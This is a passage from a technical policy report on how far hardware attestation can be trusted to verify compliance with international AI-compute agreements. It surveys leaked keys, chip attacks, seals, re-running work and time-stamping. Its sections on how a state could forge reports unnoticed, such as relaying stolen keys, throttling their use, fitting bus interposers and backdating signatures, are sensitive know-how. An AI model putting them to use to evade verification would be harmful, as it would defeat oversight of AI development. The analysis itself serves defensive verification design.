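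The transition to remote provisioning has been slow. Google (2022) planned to require it with Android 13. Google's current documentation describes support as optional under Android 15, and phones launched with Android 16 are the first that can use only remote provisioning. In February 2026 Google introduced a new root certificate and said that phones using remote provisioning would rely on it exclusively from 10 April. Bayton, in guidance for organisations that check Android attestations, reports that this switch has happened. Older phones with factory keys stay on the old root, so a cautious verifier can now recognise the phones that might have a leaked keybox, but refusing them all would also exclude many honest owners.

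### Why a careful thief might escape notice

Google lists three ways it discovers leaks: unusual patterns in attestation data, keys posted on public sites, and reports from security researchers. The first two depend on the thief using a key heavily or letting others see it.

Some Android users already rely on a relay, described by Guardsquare, in which one phone holds the keybox and answers attestation requests from many others over the internet. Users get a valid answer but never see the key, so Google can't find it by searching forums. The operator can also replace a revoked key without changing anything on the users' phones. Remote provisioning stops relays that use a keybox, but someone can still relay answers from a phone whose start-up software has a flaw.

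Heavy use can still expose such a relay. Guardsquare recommends looking for a key from one manufacturer's phone being used on another manufacturer's phone, or for sudden increases in how often a key is used to sign. A state forging reports about its own servers could avoid both by using each stolen key only for reports that identify the chip it came from, and by signing no more often than a normal machine would. It would also have no reason to sell or publish anything.

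GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* presents pinning as an alternative to trusting every key under a common root. With pinning, a verifier remembers one device's key and later accepts only that key from the device, so, like the list of trusted AMD keys discussed earlier, it would not expose this forgery.

Short-lived certificates would help against an outsider who copied an attestation key once, but a host that still has the server could extract the next key too. A host with the underlying device secret could request new certificates itself. Inspectors would probably have a better chance of discovering the theft through an informant, or by finding an interposer, than from the attestation reports.

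### MSI and PKfail: leaked boot keys

Two other leaks involved keys used to control which software may start a computer. A host can't sign attestation reports with these keys, but it could use them to start a modified BIOS or operating system that the machine accepts as legitimate.

In 2023 an extortion group published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that they included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, covering 116 MSI products. Boot Guard checks the first part of the BIOS before running it. The manufacturer generates the signing key and permanently burns a hash of the public half into the machine's fuses. MSI could use new keys in later products, but it had no practical way to make existing machines reject the leaked ones. On those machines, a host could sign a BIOS whose initial code sends false hashes to the TPM, which would defeat the boot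 record described earlier.

PKfail, a vulnerability that Binarly disclosed in July 2024, arose because several computer makers shipped hundreds of models with test keys from the BIOS supplier AMI. The keys were Platform Keys, which control the settings of Secure Boot, the system that decides which boot programs a PC will run. AMI had labelled the keys' certificates with warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys had appeared in a public code repository, protected by a four-character password.

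A Platform Key can be replaced, unlike MSI's fused hashes. The manufacturer can supply a BIOS update with a new key, or the owner can install one themselves. This protects an owner who fears intruders, but a dishonest host could keep the leaked key. Inspectors could look for the leaked key in the TPM's boot record, which normally includes the Secure Boot keys, but this works only if the host hasn't falsified the record.

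### Extracted, circulating and revoked keys

A key reported as "leaked" may have been extracted in an experiment, posted on a forum or added to a revocation list. The table lists these separately for each case covered so far.

| Keys | Extracted by researchers | Found in circulation | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Yes | No public report | Intel renewed keys after software flaws, but updates can't stop new bus-tapping thefts |
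| AMD EPYC | Yes | No public report | AMD announced no revocation in its replies on Milan |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | No public report | No public report | No known theft to act on |
| Android | Some, through TEE flaws | Yes | Google revokes certificates by serial number |
| MSI Boot Guard | Not needed; thieves took files | Yes | No practical revocation on existing machines |
| PKfail Platform Keys | Not needed; one key was online | Yes | Manufacturers and owners can replace them |

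Extracting a key in a laboratory shows that a host could steal one, but it doesn't show that any host has. A revoked key hasn't necessarily been stolen either. Google's revocation list can include keys suspended because of a software flaw, and its format allows Google to remove entries once the certificates expire, so counting the entries on one day wouldn't give the number of leaks. Google's documentation gives no total for leaked or revoked keys. There is also no public count of attestation keys stolen from Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware outside a laboratory.

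## How much an attestation should count against a state that holds the machine

The published breaks differ in what the host has to do to the server and in what an inspector could find afterwards. The table compares the main ones. Its traces column covers only evidence outside the attestation reports, because the reports look genuine.

| Break | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the host gains | Trace | Fixable on chips already sold? |
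|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow and later SGX leaks | Software | None | Attestation key | None known | Yes, with microcode and new keys |
| TPM-FAIL | Software | None | TPM signing key | None known | Yes for Intel; STMicroelectronics made a new version |
| Voltage faults on AMD | Opened server or spare chip | About $42 plus wiring | Fixed key or root secret | Wiring and altered firmware, until removed | No |
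| BadFuse on AMD Milan | Control of the firmware | None | Root secret | Permanently altered fuses | No |
| WireTap and TEE.fail on Intel | Board on the memory bus | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys | Board, until removed | No |
| Battering RAM on AMD | Board on the memory bus | $50 | False measurement | Board, until removed | No |
| DDRop on Intel TDX | Board on the memory bus | $159 | False measurement | Board, until removed | Not the underlying weakness |
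| Fabricked and Mior on AMD | Hypervisor and BIOS | None, or a graphics card | False measurement | Modified BIOS, until restored | Yes |

None of these costs would matter to a state, and the host can remove most of the traces.

### What a state can do that a university cannot

University teams found most of these breaks on small budgets and then told the vendors. A state could study the same hardware for years and tell nobody, so inspectors should expect at least the published attacks.

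*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts likely attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules mostly look for firmware bugs. Well-funded non-state groups can also use voltage faults or infer keys from a chip's power use. States also have semiconductor laboratories, where engineers strip off a chip's packaging, probe its wires and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. Such a laboratory might be able to read a device key out of an Nvidia GPU, though nobody has publicly done so.

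Ansari is somewhat reassured that this work is so slow that even a state could hardly do it to thousands of chips. But engineers who take one chip apart may find a design flaw that they can exploit with software on all the others. WireTap is also fast enough for a state to use on a large cluster. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

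A state can also order people to help, and staff at a data centre could not easily refuse the order or report it later. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant DDRop's board, or a modified memory module, while the equipment is in transit. A backdoor in the chip itself is harder to keep secret. One interviewee told Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) that many people at a manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because such changes require several layers of approval.

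The vendor's home state, which for Intel, AMD and Nvidia is the United States, may have an easier route. If the American government forced a vendor to certify a key made outside any chip, the holder of that key could sign any report. AMD would not need a new certificate for some reports. *TEE Anchor* explains that the signing key AMD offers to cloud providers comes from a seed that AMD's own service manages. There is no public evidence that any government has done this.

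The same report can therefore be stronger evidence for some inspectors than for others. If American inspectors visited a Chinese data centre full of American chips, the host would control the machines but not the chip vendor, whereas Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would be dealing with a government that might control both.

### What one valid report does to suspicion

Inspectors can express the weight of a report as a likelihood ratio:

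likelihood ratio = chance of a valid report if the host complied / chance of a valid report if the host cheated

Suppose the inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it is complying. A compliant host's servers sometimes break down, so assume that it returns a valid report 98% of the time. The inspectors multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds of compliance.

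If an honest host returns a valid report 98% of the time and a cheating host does so 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 98/2 = 49. A valid report then raises the odds that the host is honest from 9 to 1 to 441 to 1, and suspicion falls from 10% to about 0.2%. If the cheating host succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio is 98/90, or about 1.09. The odds then rise only to 9.8 to 1, and suspicion falls to about 9%.

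| Cheating host's chance of a valid report | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a valid report, from 10% | Suspicion after a valid report, from 50% | Suspicion after a missing report, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.2% | 2% | 84% |
| 20% | 4.9 | 2.2% | 17% | 82% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.4% | 34% | 74% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9.3% | 48% | 36% |

Nobody has measured which row applies to a real state. Fabricked and Mior worked reliably in the laboratory, which suggests that a host with a working method would rarely fail. The inspectors' main uncertainty is whether the host has such a method and is willing to use it. For a capable state with unsealed Intel TDX servers, DDRop suggests that the bottom row is closer to the truth than the top one.

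In the bottom row, a missing report is stronger evidence than a valid one. It raises the inspectors' suspicion from 10% to 36%, while a valid report lowers it by less than one percentage point. A rule that let the host skip reports without consequences would waste the stronger evidence.

The calculation also depends on what "cheated" means. If the host does its forbidden training on undeclared chips in another building, the declared servers can run the approved software and attest accurately. A cheating host then returns valid reports 98% of the time, just like a compliant one, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat finding hidden chips as a separate problem and expect it to become unmanageable first as dangerous training needs less hardware. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million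 frontier AI chips to an owner but located only 15% of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a determined search would locate more chips.

### Why a thousand reports may be worth little more than one

A host that can forge a report for one server can usually forge reports for others of the same model. The reports are therefore not independent, and inspectors can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios together. If they could, reports from a few dozen servers would be enough to settle almost any doubt.

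Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheating host has a method that works on every server. Without it, each false report has a 2% chance of passing. To keep the numbers simple, assume that honest servers never fail. A cheating host's chance of getting one report accepted is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

and one valid report lowers suspicion from 10% to 1.3%. Inspectors who treated the next two reports as independent would calculate suspicions of 0.15% and then 0.02%. In fact, the chance that a cheating host gets *n* reports accepted is

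0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02ⁿ

which never falls below 10%. Suspicion therefore levels off at 1.1%, whether the inspectors collect two reports or a thousand. To get below that, they need evidence about whether the host has the method, or evidence that the method can't falsify.

More reports still help if forging each one takes extra work, as with DDRop, which needs one board per server. A software-only method such as Fabricked adds almost no work per server.

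A complete set of reports from many servers can also be suspicious. If each honest server fails to report 2% of the time, a compliant host with 1,000 servers should be missing about 20 reports. A careful forger would leave some out to avoid this suspicion.

### Reports that incriminate the host

A valid report may carry the measurement of a forbidden training program, or come from a chip that the host never declared. The host would have good reason to suppress such a report and no reason to forge it, so the published attacks weaken it much less than they weaken a report that clears the host.

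Suppose a cheating host has a 5% chance of letting an incriminating attestation report out by mistake, and a compliant host has a 0.01% chance of facing one through error or a frame-up. The report is then 500 times as likely if the host cheated, and this likelihood ratio raises a 10% suspicion of cheating to 98%. These figures are invented, but the two chances could easily differ this much when the host has had sole control of the machine.

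The accused state could reply that somebody stole the key and framed it. This would be hard to believe if extracting the key required opening a server that the state was guarding, but more plausible if the accuser were the vendor's home state. If the chance of a frame-up were 1%, the report would be only five times as likely if the state were cheating than if it were not, and the probability that it was cheating would rise to 36%.

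A host might also let inspectors find a small violation to draw attention away from a larger one. The report would still be good evidence of the small violation, but the inspectors should not assume that it covers every violation.

### Seals, cameras and nuclear inspections

Arms control inspectors also have to rely on equipment in buildings that the other side controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras and seals in nuclear facilities and returns to check whether anyone has tampered with them. It also examines a facility's design, partly by visiting during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Attestation is weaker because it uses the inspected party's own computer as the measuring instrument.

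Inspectors need to know that the host has not altered the equipment they bring, and the host needs to know that the equipment does not contain a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design for monitoring devices in data centres. The host could scan the devices and take apart a random sample, while the inspectors put them in tamper-evident cases and regularly examine a sample. The host's representatives would accompany the inspectors throughout, as they have in nuclear arms control for decades.

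Inspectors could seal servers in the same way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes between enclosures that show signs of tampering and enclosures that respond to it by disabling the chip or destroying its keys. The first kind is probably quicker to build, while the second may need a battery and can destroy expensive hardware after a false alarm. The paper also describes an enclosure that generates the signing key from the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls. Anyone who cut through the mesh would change those properties and lose the key.

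Seals have a mixed record too. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. They found four products on sale certified at the top level of FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic devices. None of the four had been publicly broken, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. It is unclear whether any would withstand an attack by a state.

Inspectors do not need perfect seals if a cheating host has to open many servers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple formula for random checks of newly made devices, which also works for seals:

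chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of devices that inspectors examine and n is the number of altered devices. If a factory slips in 1,000 altered devices and inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device. If the host has opened 100 of 10,000 sealed servers and inspectors examine 300, they have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one opened server. If they recognise a tampered seal only half the time, their chance of catching the host drops to about 78%.

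If the host in the earlier example, which can forge 90% of its reports, must also pass a seal inspection that catches it 95% of the time, a clean result on both lowers suspicion from 10% to about 0.5%. Most of that drop comes from the seals, since a clean report alone lowers suspicion only to 9%.

Servers in a large cluster need frequent repairs, and every repair that opens a case gives the host a chance to tamper with the hardware. Inspectors would have to watch the work or treat the server as unsealed afterwards. Petrie and Aarne list how often AI hardware needs maintenance as an open question for their design.

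Attestation also presents a problem that nuclear material does not, because a host can copy a key before inspectors fit a seal and leave the chip exactly as it was. *TEE Anchor* mentions that an owner can use a feature called SGX Factory Reset to reset some of the information that an attacker might use to forge reports. Inspectors could require this on Intel servers immediately after sealing them. AMD's root secret is in the chip's fuses, so the safest course would be to seal new AMD chips before the host has been alone with them.

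Ansari proposes applying the nuclear standard to chips, under which a state may still be able to break its own chips but should not be able to do so without leaving evidence that inspectors can find later. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, had similarly suggested that tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Current servers don't meet the nuclear standard by themselves, because nothing in them records that someone attached an interposer for an hour.

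### Tying a report to a known site

A seal on a declared server is of little use if the attestation report comes from a different server. Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor can certify which machines belong to a site, but only if the site's operator is honest. *Proof of Cloud* calls the data centre "a disinterested, mutually trusted third party", a description that does not fit a state hiding a forbidden training run.

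The inspecting body could issue the certificates itself, since TEE Anchor allows any organisation to do this without the vendor's help. On their first visit, inspectors would request a report from each processor, check it against the vendor's root key, and sign a certificate for its chip identifier. They could later withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. The check added about 5 milliseconds to verifying each report in *TEE Anchor*'s tests on Intel hardware.

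As with a list of trusted keys, the host could still extract the keys of certified chips, and it could also move a certified processor to another building. A verifier therefore needs both site certificates and seals. The certificate identifies the chip, and the seal shows that the chip has stayed in the same server and that nobody has opened the server.

The TPM method in *Proof of Cloud* could add some evidence about the software beneath the virtual machine. However, the method is built for Intel TDX, and *Proof of Cloud* explains that AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record enough about software that starts after the virtual machine launches to support the same method.

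### Using chips from more than one vendor

Inspectors could ask for the same evidence from hardware made by different companies, because if one vendor's key had leaked, the other's might still be safe. For future hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification. A device would operate only if both processors gave the same answer, so each bloc could trust the result without trusting the other's chip. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of an AI chip.

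Mixing chips from different vendors helps less than it seems to on today's servers. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, so a host that has learned to tap one vendor's memory bus has already done much of the work needed to tap the other's. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are also all subject to the US government, so a mixture of their chips would not reassure a state that feared American pressure on the vendors.

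Duplicate processors have another drawback. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor could be enough to sabotage the chip it is supposed to monitor. If a device has two processors that must agree, either bloc can stop the other's computers by making its own processor disagree. A device with three processors could follow the majority.

### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors can also check the computation itself. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the host declares its training code, data and results, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trust. If the host trained the declared model, each repeated segment should produce approximately the declared result.

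If 5% of the declared segments are false and the inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. They don't need to trust any key in the host's servers, so stolen attestation keys wouldn't help the host pass.

A host that hasn't done the declared work may still be able to pass the test by inventing data or intermediate results, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an open problem. The inspectors also need to handle the host's secrets. One solution is a small cluster that the inspectors own and operate in a room the host guards, so that the host can control what information leaves.

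If the inspectors' trusted chips are the same model as the host's, a backdoor in that model could affect both. The inspectors could convert the code to run on another vendor's hardware, or simulate the host's chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation runs about 10,000 times slower, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

Re-running a declared job also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computation a cluster had done and compare that with the declared total. A host could still hide a small amount of work within the estimate's margin of error.

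Attestation would still be useful here because a signed report commits the host to a specific account of what each server ran, which inspectors can check by re-running segments of the computation. If they choose the segments only after receiving the signed account, the host cannot adjust it to fit the sample.

### What proposals for AI agreements assume

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and none relies on attestation alone. Seven would use on-site inspectors, five would use tamper-proof cameras, and three would re-run declared work. Only four would use features inside the chip to verify what it is doing, and all four would add inspectors, cameras and separate monitoring devices.

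The main technical papers are also cautious about existing chips. According to Ansari, a 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance by RAND, an American research institute, warned that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The report also called for more research on how to keep such mechanisms secure while an adversary has the device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

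Petrie and Aarne consider the kind of TEE-based training records examined in this report relatively quick to introduce, but probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They would use the records for domestic regulation, where it may be hard to hide a major effort to break the TEEs, and between states as an interim measure backed by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies. They wrote this in April 2025, before WireTap and TEE.fail. Attacks have since become cheaper, which strengthens their case for the additional measures.

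Baker and colleagues propose six methods, each designed to provide a largely separate check: security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. To defeat the technical checks, a state needs staff to find flaws, fit boards or change chip designs, and any of them might talk. But the state may need only a small, closely watched group. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development, and so the number who could reveal a violation.

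Some proposals include a fallback in case verification fails. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips whenever the available methods could not give enough assurance about their use. Inspectors or other approved means would then continually confirm that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback when they argue that a control regime for declared chips is technically sufficient. Their argument holds even if attestation is worthless, because an inspector can see whether a building has power.

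However, *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that switching chips off would deprive states of the economic benefits of running existing AI models as well as the ability to train new ones. It also argues that a high perceived chance of subversion could undermine an agreement even if nobody had subverted the monitoring. A newly published attack could have that effect overnight, because it would cast doubt on every server of the affected type at once.

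Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. Similarly, when the IAEA's records don't add up, it has to repeat the inventory of a nuclear facility, which takes time and money. After an attack like DDRop, the equivalent would be to open and examine a large sample of servers. An agreement would need to give inspectors that right in advance, because a guilty host would have a strong reason to refuse it afterwards.

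### Whether hardened chips would be enough

The optimists mostly want to build something better than today's TEEs rather than defend them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and putting both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would check how the owner used the chip and could enforce agreed rules. In the more robust version that Petrie and Aarne describe, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, so inspectors do not have to trust the AI chip.

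Their strongest argument is that designers would no longer have to trade security for speed, as Intel did when it weakened its memory encryption for servers. A separate security processor can be small, slow and open to public inspection, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its software is correct. The evidence from iPhones is somewhat encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work which found that publicly known methods of breaking into iPhones worked only if the owner had not updated the software for several years. But a cheating host would avoid updates, unlike iPhone owners, who usually benefit from them.

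*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes instead to spread thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. Each would stop an essential function unless it found a current licence, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating a single component. Ansari budgets under 40,000 transistors per block, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that this budget leaves enough room for defences against voltage faults and power measurements, which take up a lot of space in payment cards.

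Baker and colleagues are more sceptical about relying on any security feature inside an AI chip. Companies release new AI chips quickly and have little incentive to delay them for security testing. One hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had managed to get. If a flaw is in the silicon, replacing the chips may be the only complete fix, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, such features will have permanent flaws that a state could exploit. They still think secure on-chip features could eventually give the most precise evidence.

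The devices sceptics prefer, which sit outside the chip, are easier to replace and can come from suppliers the inspectors trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to design a system that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Passive optical splitters would copy the traffic on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world, and the system would record hashes of it. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and send it to a secure facility for checking. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the system needed, so neither could choose them alone. A host could still run a forbidden job inside the cluster, but the design aims to stop the host from secretly sending the results out through those connections. It would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building,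 so inspectors would still need to control the doors.

Hardened chips may well prove much stronger than current ones, but nobody can test this yet because no finished product exists. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI, from the time a manufacturer starts work. They think firmware changes or add-on devices might be ready in two to four years if these prove easy to integrate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that early versions may have to compromise on security. An agreement signed before any of these options is ready would have to rely on existing servers, whose reports need support from seals, inspectors and re-run work.

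## Whether a stolen key discredits earlier records

An inspecting body would probably keep every report it received. If it learned years later that the host could have stolen the keys that signed them, it would have to decide how much to trust the old reports. That would be hard, because a digital signature doesn't show when someone made it.

Estonia has had this problem with ordinary legal documents. Its law has given digital signatures the same force as handwritten ones since 2000, and the program that checks them displays a "Signed on" time. Mets and Parsovs (2019), in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, point out that this time proves only that the signature existed by then, and that the label should be read as "Signed before". The signed data also includes a time from the signer's computer, but the signer can set that clock to anything.

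AMD's attestation reports don't include the time, so the date on an archived report comes from whoever filed it. If the signing key has leaked, someone may have forged the report after the theft and backdated it. The report may also have been false from the start, because the host already had the key or had made the chip sign a false measurement. Time-stamps can rule out backdating, but a time-stamped report may still be false.

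### How a time-stamp works

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), an internet standard known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual method for dating a document. The user sends the document's hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result, and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the document, so a host could have secret records time-stamped. Anyone who later receives the document can hash it, compare the result with the hash in the token, and conclude that the document existed before the stated time.

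For a signed document, the hash has to cover the signature, as Adams and colleagues specify. Otherwise a host could get a time-stamp for an unsigned false report today, steal the key next year, and add the signature then.

A time-stamp sets only the latest time at which someone could have signed a record. For an attestation report, the inspectors' nonce also sets the earliest. If the inspectors send the nonce at 9:00 and submit the report's hash for time-stamping at 9:05, someone must have signed the report in those five minutes.

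The inspectors could keep the hashes themselves, which would take 480 kilobytes a day for 10,000 servers each reporting one 48-byte SHA-384 hash daily. But a host accused based on an old report might reply that the inspectors had altered their archive. Adams and colleagues suggest getting timestamp tokens from two authorities, in case a thief steals one authority's key. Under an AI agreement, each side could choose one authority, so a false date would require both authorities to cheat.

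### One report in four situations

Suppose that an agreement had been in force in 2025, and that these events concerned one server:

- 13 January 2025: the manufacturer delivers the server to the host.
- 10 March 2025: the server signs a report that it ran the declared training program.
- 22 September 2025: someone copies the server's attestation key.
- 5 February 2026: the vendor learns of the theft and revokes the server's certificate.

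If the inspectors received the report's hash on 11 March, they can give the report as much weight as they did before the theft. A forger working in September could not produce a different report with the same hash.

The lodged hash also protects the inspectors against a dishonest excuse. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002), a paper on limiting the damage from leaked keys, mentions signers who use a leak to disown a document they signed. A host caught by an incriminating report from March could publish its own server's key in September and blame an unknown forger. The excuse fails if the inspectors can show that the report existed in March.

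Now suppose that only the host kept the report. In 2026 it produces a file dated 10 March 2025, with a valid signature. Anyone who had the key could have written that file at any time after 22 September, and the host can edit the file's date and any logs that mention it. The nonce from March doesn't rule out forgery, because the host still knows it and can put it in a forged report. If the report clears the host, it is now almost worthless as evidence. An incriminating report from the host's own files would be stronger evidence, since the host had no reason to forge it.

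The date of the theft may also be unknown. Inspectors might find an interposer in the server on 5 February 2026, with nobody willing to tell them when it was installed. The hash lodged on 11 March 2025 helps only if the theft came later. If the theft was equally likely on any of the 388 days since delivery, there is a 15% chance that it came before 11 March. For a hash lodged on 5 January 2026, the chance that the theft came first is 92%. Older reports are therefore safer than recent ones, provided someone lodged their hashes at the time.

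That calculation favors the host too much, because a state that planned to cheat would probably copy the key early. Inspectors could improve on it with evidence about the server itself. If they had sealed the server on delivery, found the seal intact on 1 June, and trusted the seal, they could rule out an earlier theft by anyone who had to open the case. Reports lodged before 1 June could then not have been backdated with a key stolen that way.

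In the last situation, the host had sole access to the server from 13 January and could have taken the key immediately, for example by a voltage attack on an AMD Milan chip. Suppose the host copied the key on 14 January. On 10 March it runs a forbidden program, receives the inspectors' nonce, writes a false report on a laptop, signs it with the copied key, and answers within seconds. The inspectors lodge the hash the next day. Every date in their archive is correct, and a time-stamp will prove for decades that the report existed in March 2025, but the report was already false then, and adding later time-stamps cannot make it true.

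A host with the key could also sign a dozen contradictory reports in March, have them all time-stamped, and later produce whichever suited it. RFC 3161 forbids the time-stamping authority from naming the requester in the token, so the inspectors couldn't tell from one token how many others the host had obtained. They should accept only one answer to each nonce and insist on receiving the answer's hash directly. The host then can't switch to a different report if power records or re-run training later contradict the first.

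### Revocation dates and theft dates

Adams and colleagues give an example procedure in which a verifier accepts a signature made with a revoked certificate if its time-stamp is earlier than the revocation. Under this rule, the report lodged on 11 March would pass, as it should, but so would a forgery that the thief signed and time-stamped in November, because the vendor didn't revoke the certificate until February. The thief had 136 days to produce false records that would still pass after the revocation.

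Adams and colleagues allow for some delay in reporting a stolen key. A policy can give signers a fixed period to report the theft, and a signature may not be guaranteed valid until that period ends. This works when an outsider steals a company's key, because the company wants the theft known, but a host that copied its own server's key would never report it.

RFC 5280 (Cooper et al., 2008, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*), the internet standard for certificates and revocation lists, provides a more suitable date, called the "invalidity date". This is the date on which the private key is known or suspected to have been compromised, and it can be earlier than the revocation date. In the example, the vendor would enter 22 September 2025 if it knew when the theft happened.

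However, the field is optional, and software that doesn't recognise it may ignore it. The standard procedure also checks whether a certificate is valid now, and software doesn't have to support checking whether it was valid on a past date. An ordinary program would therefore reject the March report after the revocation, even though the report's hash was lodged six months before the theft.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, deals with this differently in its rules for certificate authorities. An authority that learns a key was compromised before its certificate was revoked should move the revocation date itself back. Mozilla acknowledges that this departs from RFC 5280 and explains that some software reads the date of compromise from that field.

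An inspecting body could apply the principle behind both rules by comparing each time-stamp with the earliest date on which the host could have taken the key. If the host held a server unsealed from the start, that date is the day of delivery. The inspectors would then reject any report from that server that favoured the host, however promptly they had lodged it. This is harsh on an honest host, but the host could avoid it by letting inspectors seal new servers on arrival.

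The theft of a time-stamping authority's own key does more damage because it puts the dates themselves in doubt. If an authority retires its key for an innocent reason and the revocation list gives that reason, its earlier tokens remain valid. Under RFC 3161, however, no token signed with a stolen key can be trusted, whatever its date. The authority's log of tokens might still help separate genuine tokens from backdated ones.

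Stolen keys can remain useful to attackers after their certificates expire. In 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia and leaked two certificates with their private keys, which Nvidia had used to sign software, not attestation reports. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but attackers still signed malware with them, because Windows made an exception for drivers signed with older certificates to keep old hardware working. Rejecting everything signed with the two certificates would have blocked the malware, but also Nvidia's genuine old drivers. If an attestation key leaked, inspectors who had relied on unanchored reports would likewise have to choose between rejecting genuine reports and possibly accepting forged ones.

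### Signatures that a later theft cannot forge

Forward-secure signature schemes protect old records even without a time-stamp. In the scheme from Bellare and Miner (1999), *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, the public key stays fixed, but the signer replaces the secret key at regular intervals, such as every night, and erases the old one, so someone who steals the current secret key can't forge signatures for earlier periods.

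At the heart of their scheme, the signer replaces each secret number by squaring it:

tomorrow's secret = (today's secret)² mod N

where N is the product of two large primes. Anyone can square a number, but without knowing the primes, finding a square root mod N is as hard as factoring N.

A toy version with N = 77 can run for three days. Monday's secret is 17. Squaring it gives 289, and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 58, which is Tuesday's secret. The same step gives 53 for Wednesday and then 37, which the signer publishes at the start as the public key. To check a signature, the verifier uses three squarings for Monday, two for Tuesday and one for Wednesday, so a signature made with Wednesday's secret doesn't pass as Monday's. A thief who breaks in on Wednesday finds 53 and can compute the public key from it, but would have to reverse the squaring to recover 58 or 17. Trial and error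 works with numbers this small, but not with a real N, which has hundreds of digits.

In AMD's chain of seeds, by contrast, a newer seed yields the older ones, so the chain protects a chip's future reports after an update but not reports from before the theft.

A chip could protect both past and future records if it regularly made a new random key and erased the old one, but someone would have to certify each new key. The 2002 paper on forward security considers very frequent changes impractical because users need a trusted public place to look up the current key. This objection is weaker for an inspecting body with a fixed list of servers, and Google already certifies new keys for Android phones.

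The permanent secret in a chip's fuses is a bigger obstacle to forward security. If the chip computes its signing keys from that secret alone, anyone who reads the secret can recompute them all, including those the chip has erased. A forward-secure chip would have to keep its secret in memory it can overwrite.

Even then, if the host in the example copied the first secret on 14 January, it could keep squaring it to obtain every later one. The host also controls the power, so it could switch a server off in March before the chip erased that day's secret, then restart it in September and try to make it sign a record for March. Inspectors could prevent this by making each new nonce trigger a change of key and rejecting any signature made after the period it covers had closed.

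### How far the doubt spreads

A single theft can cast doubt on very different numbers of records, depending on what the attacker gained.

| What the attacker has | Old records in doubt | What could narrow the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Reports that name that chip | Hashes lodged before the earliest possible theft |
| A method that works on a whole model | Reports from every chip of that model within the attacker's reach | Seals, and records of who held each chip |
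| One key in a group scheme such as Intel's EPID | Reports from the whole group | The stolen key, which can identify its own signatures |
| A way to break the signature scheme | Every report signed with that scheme | Hashes lodged before the break |

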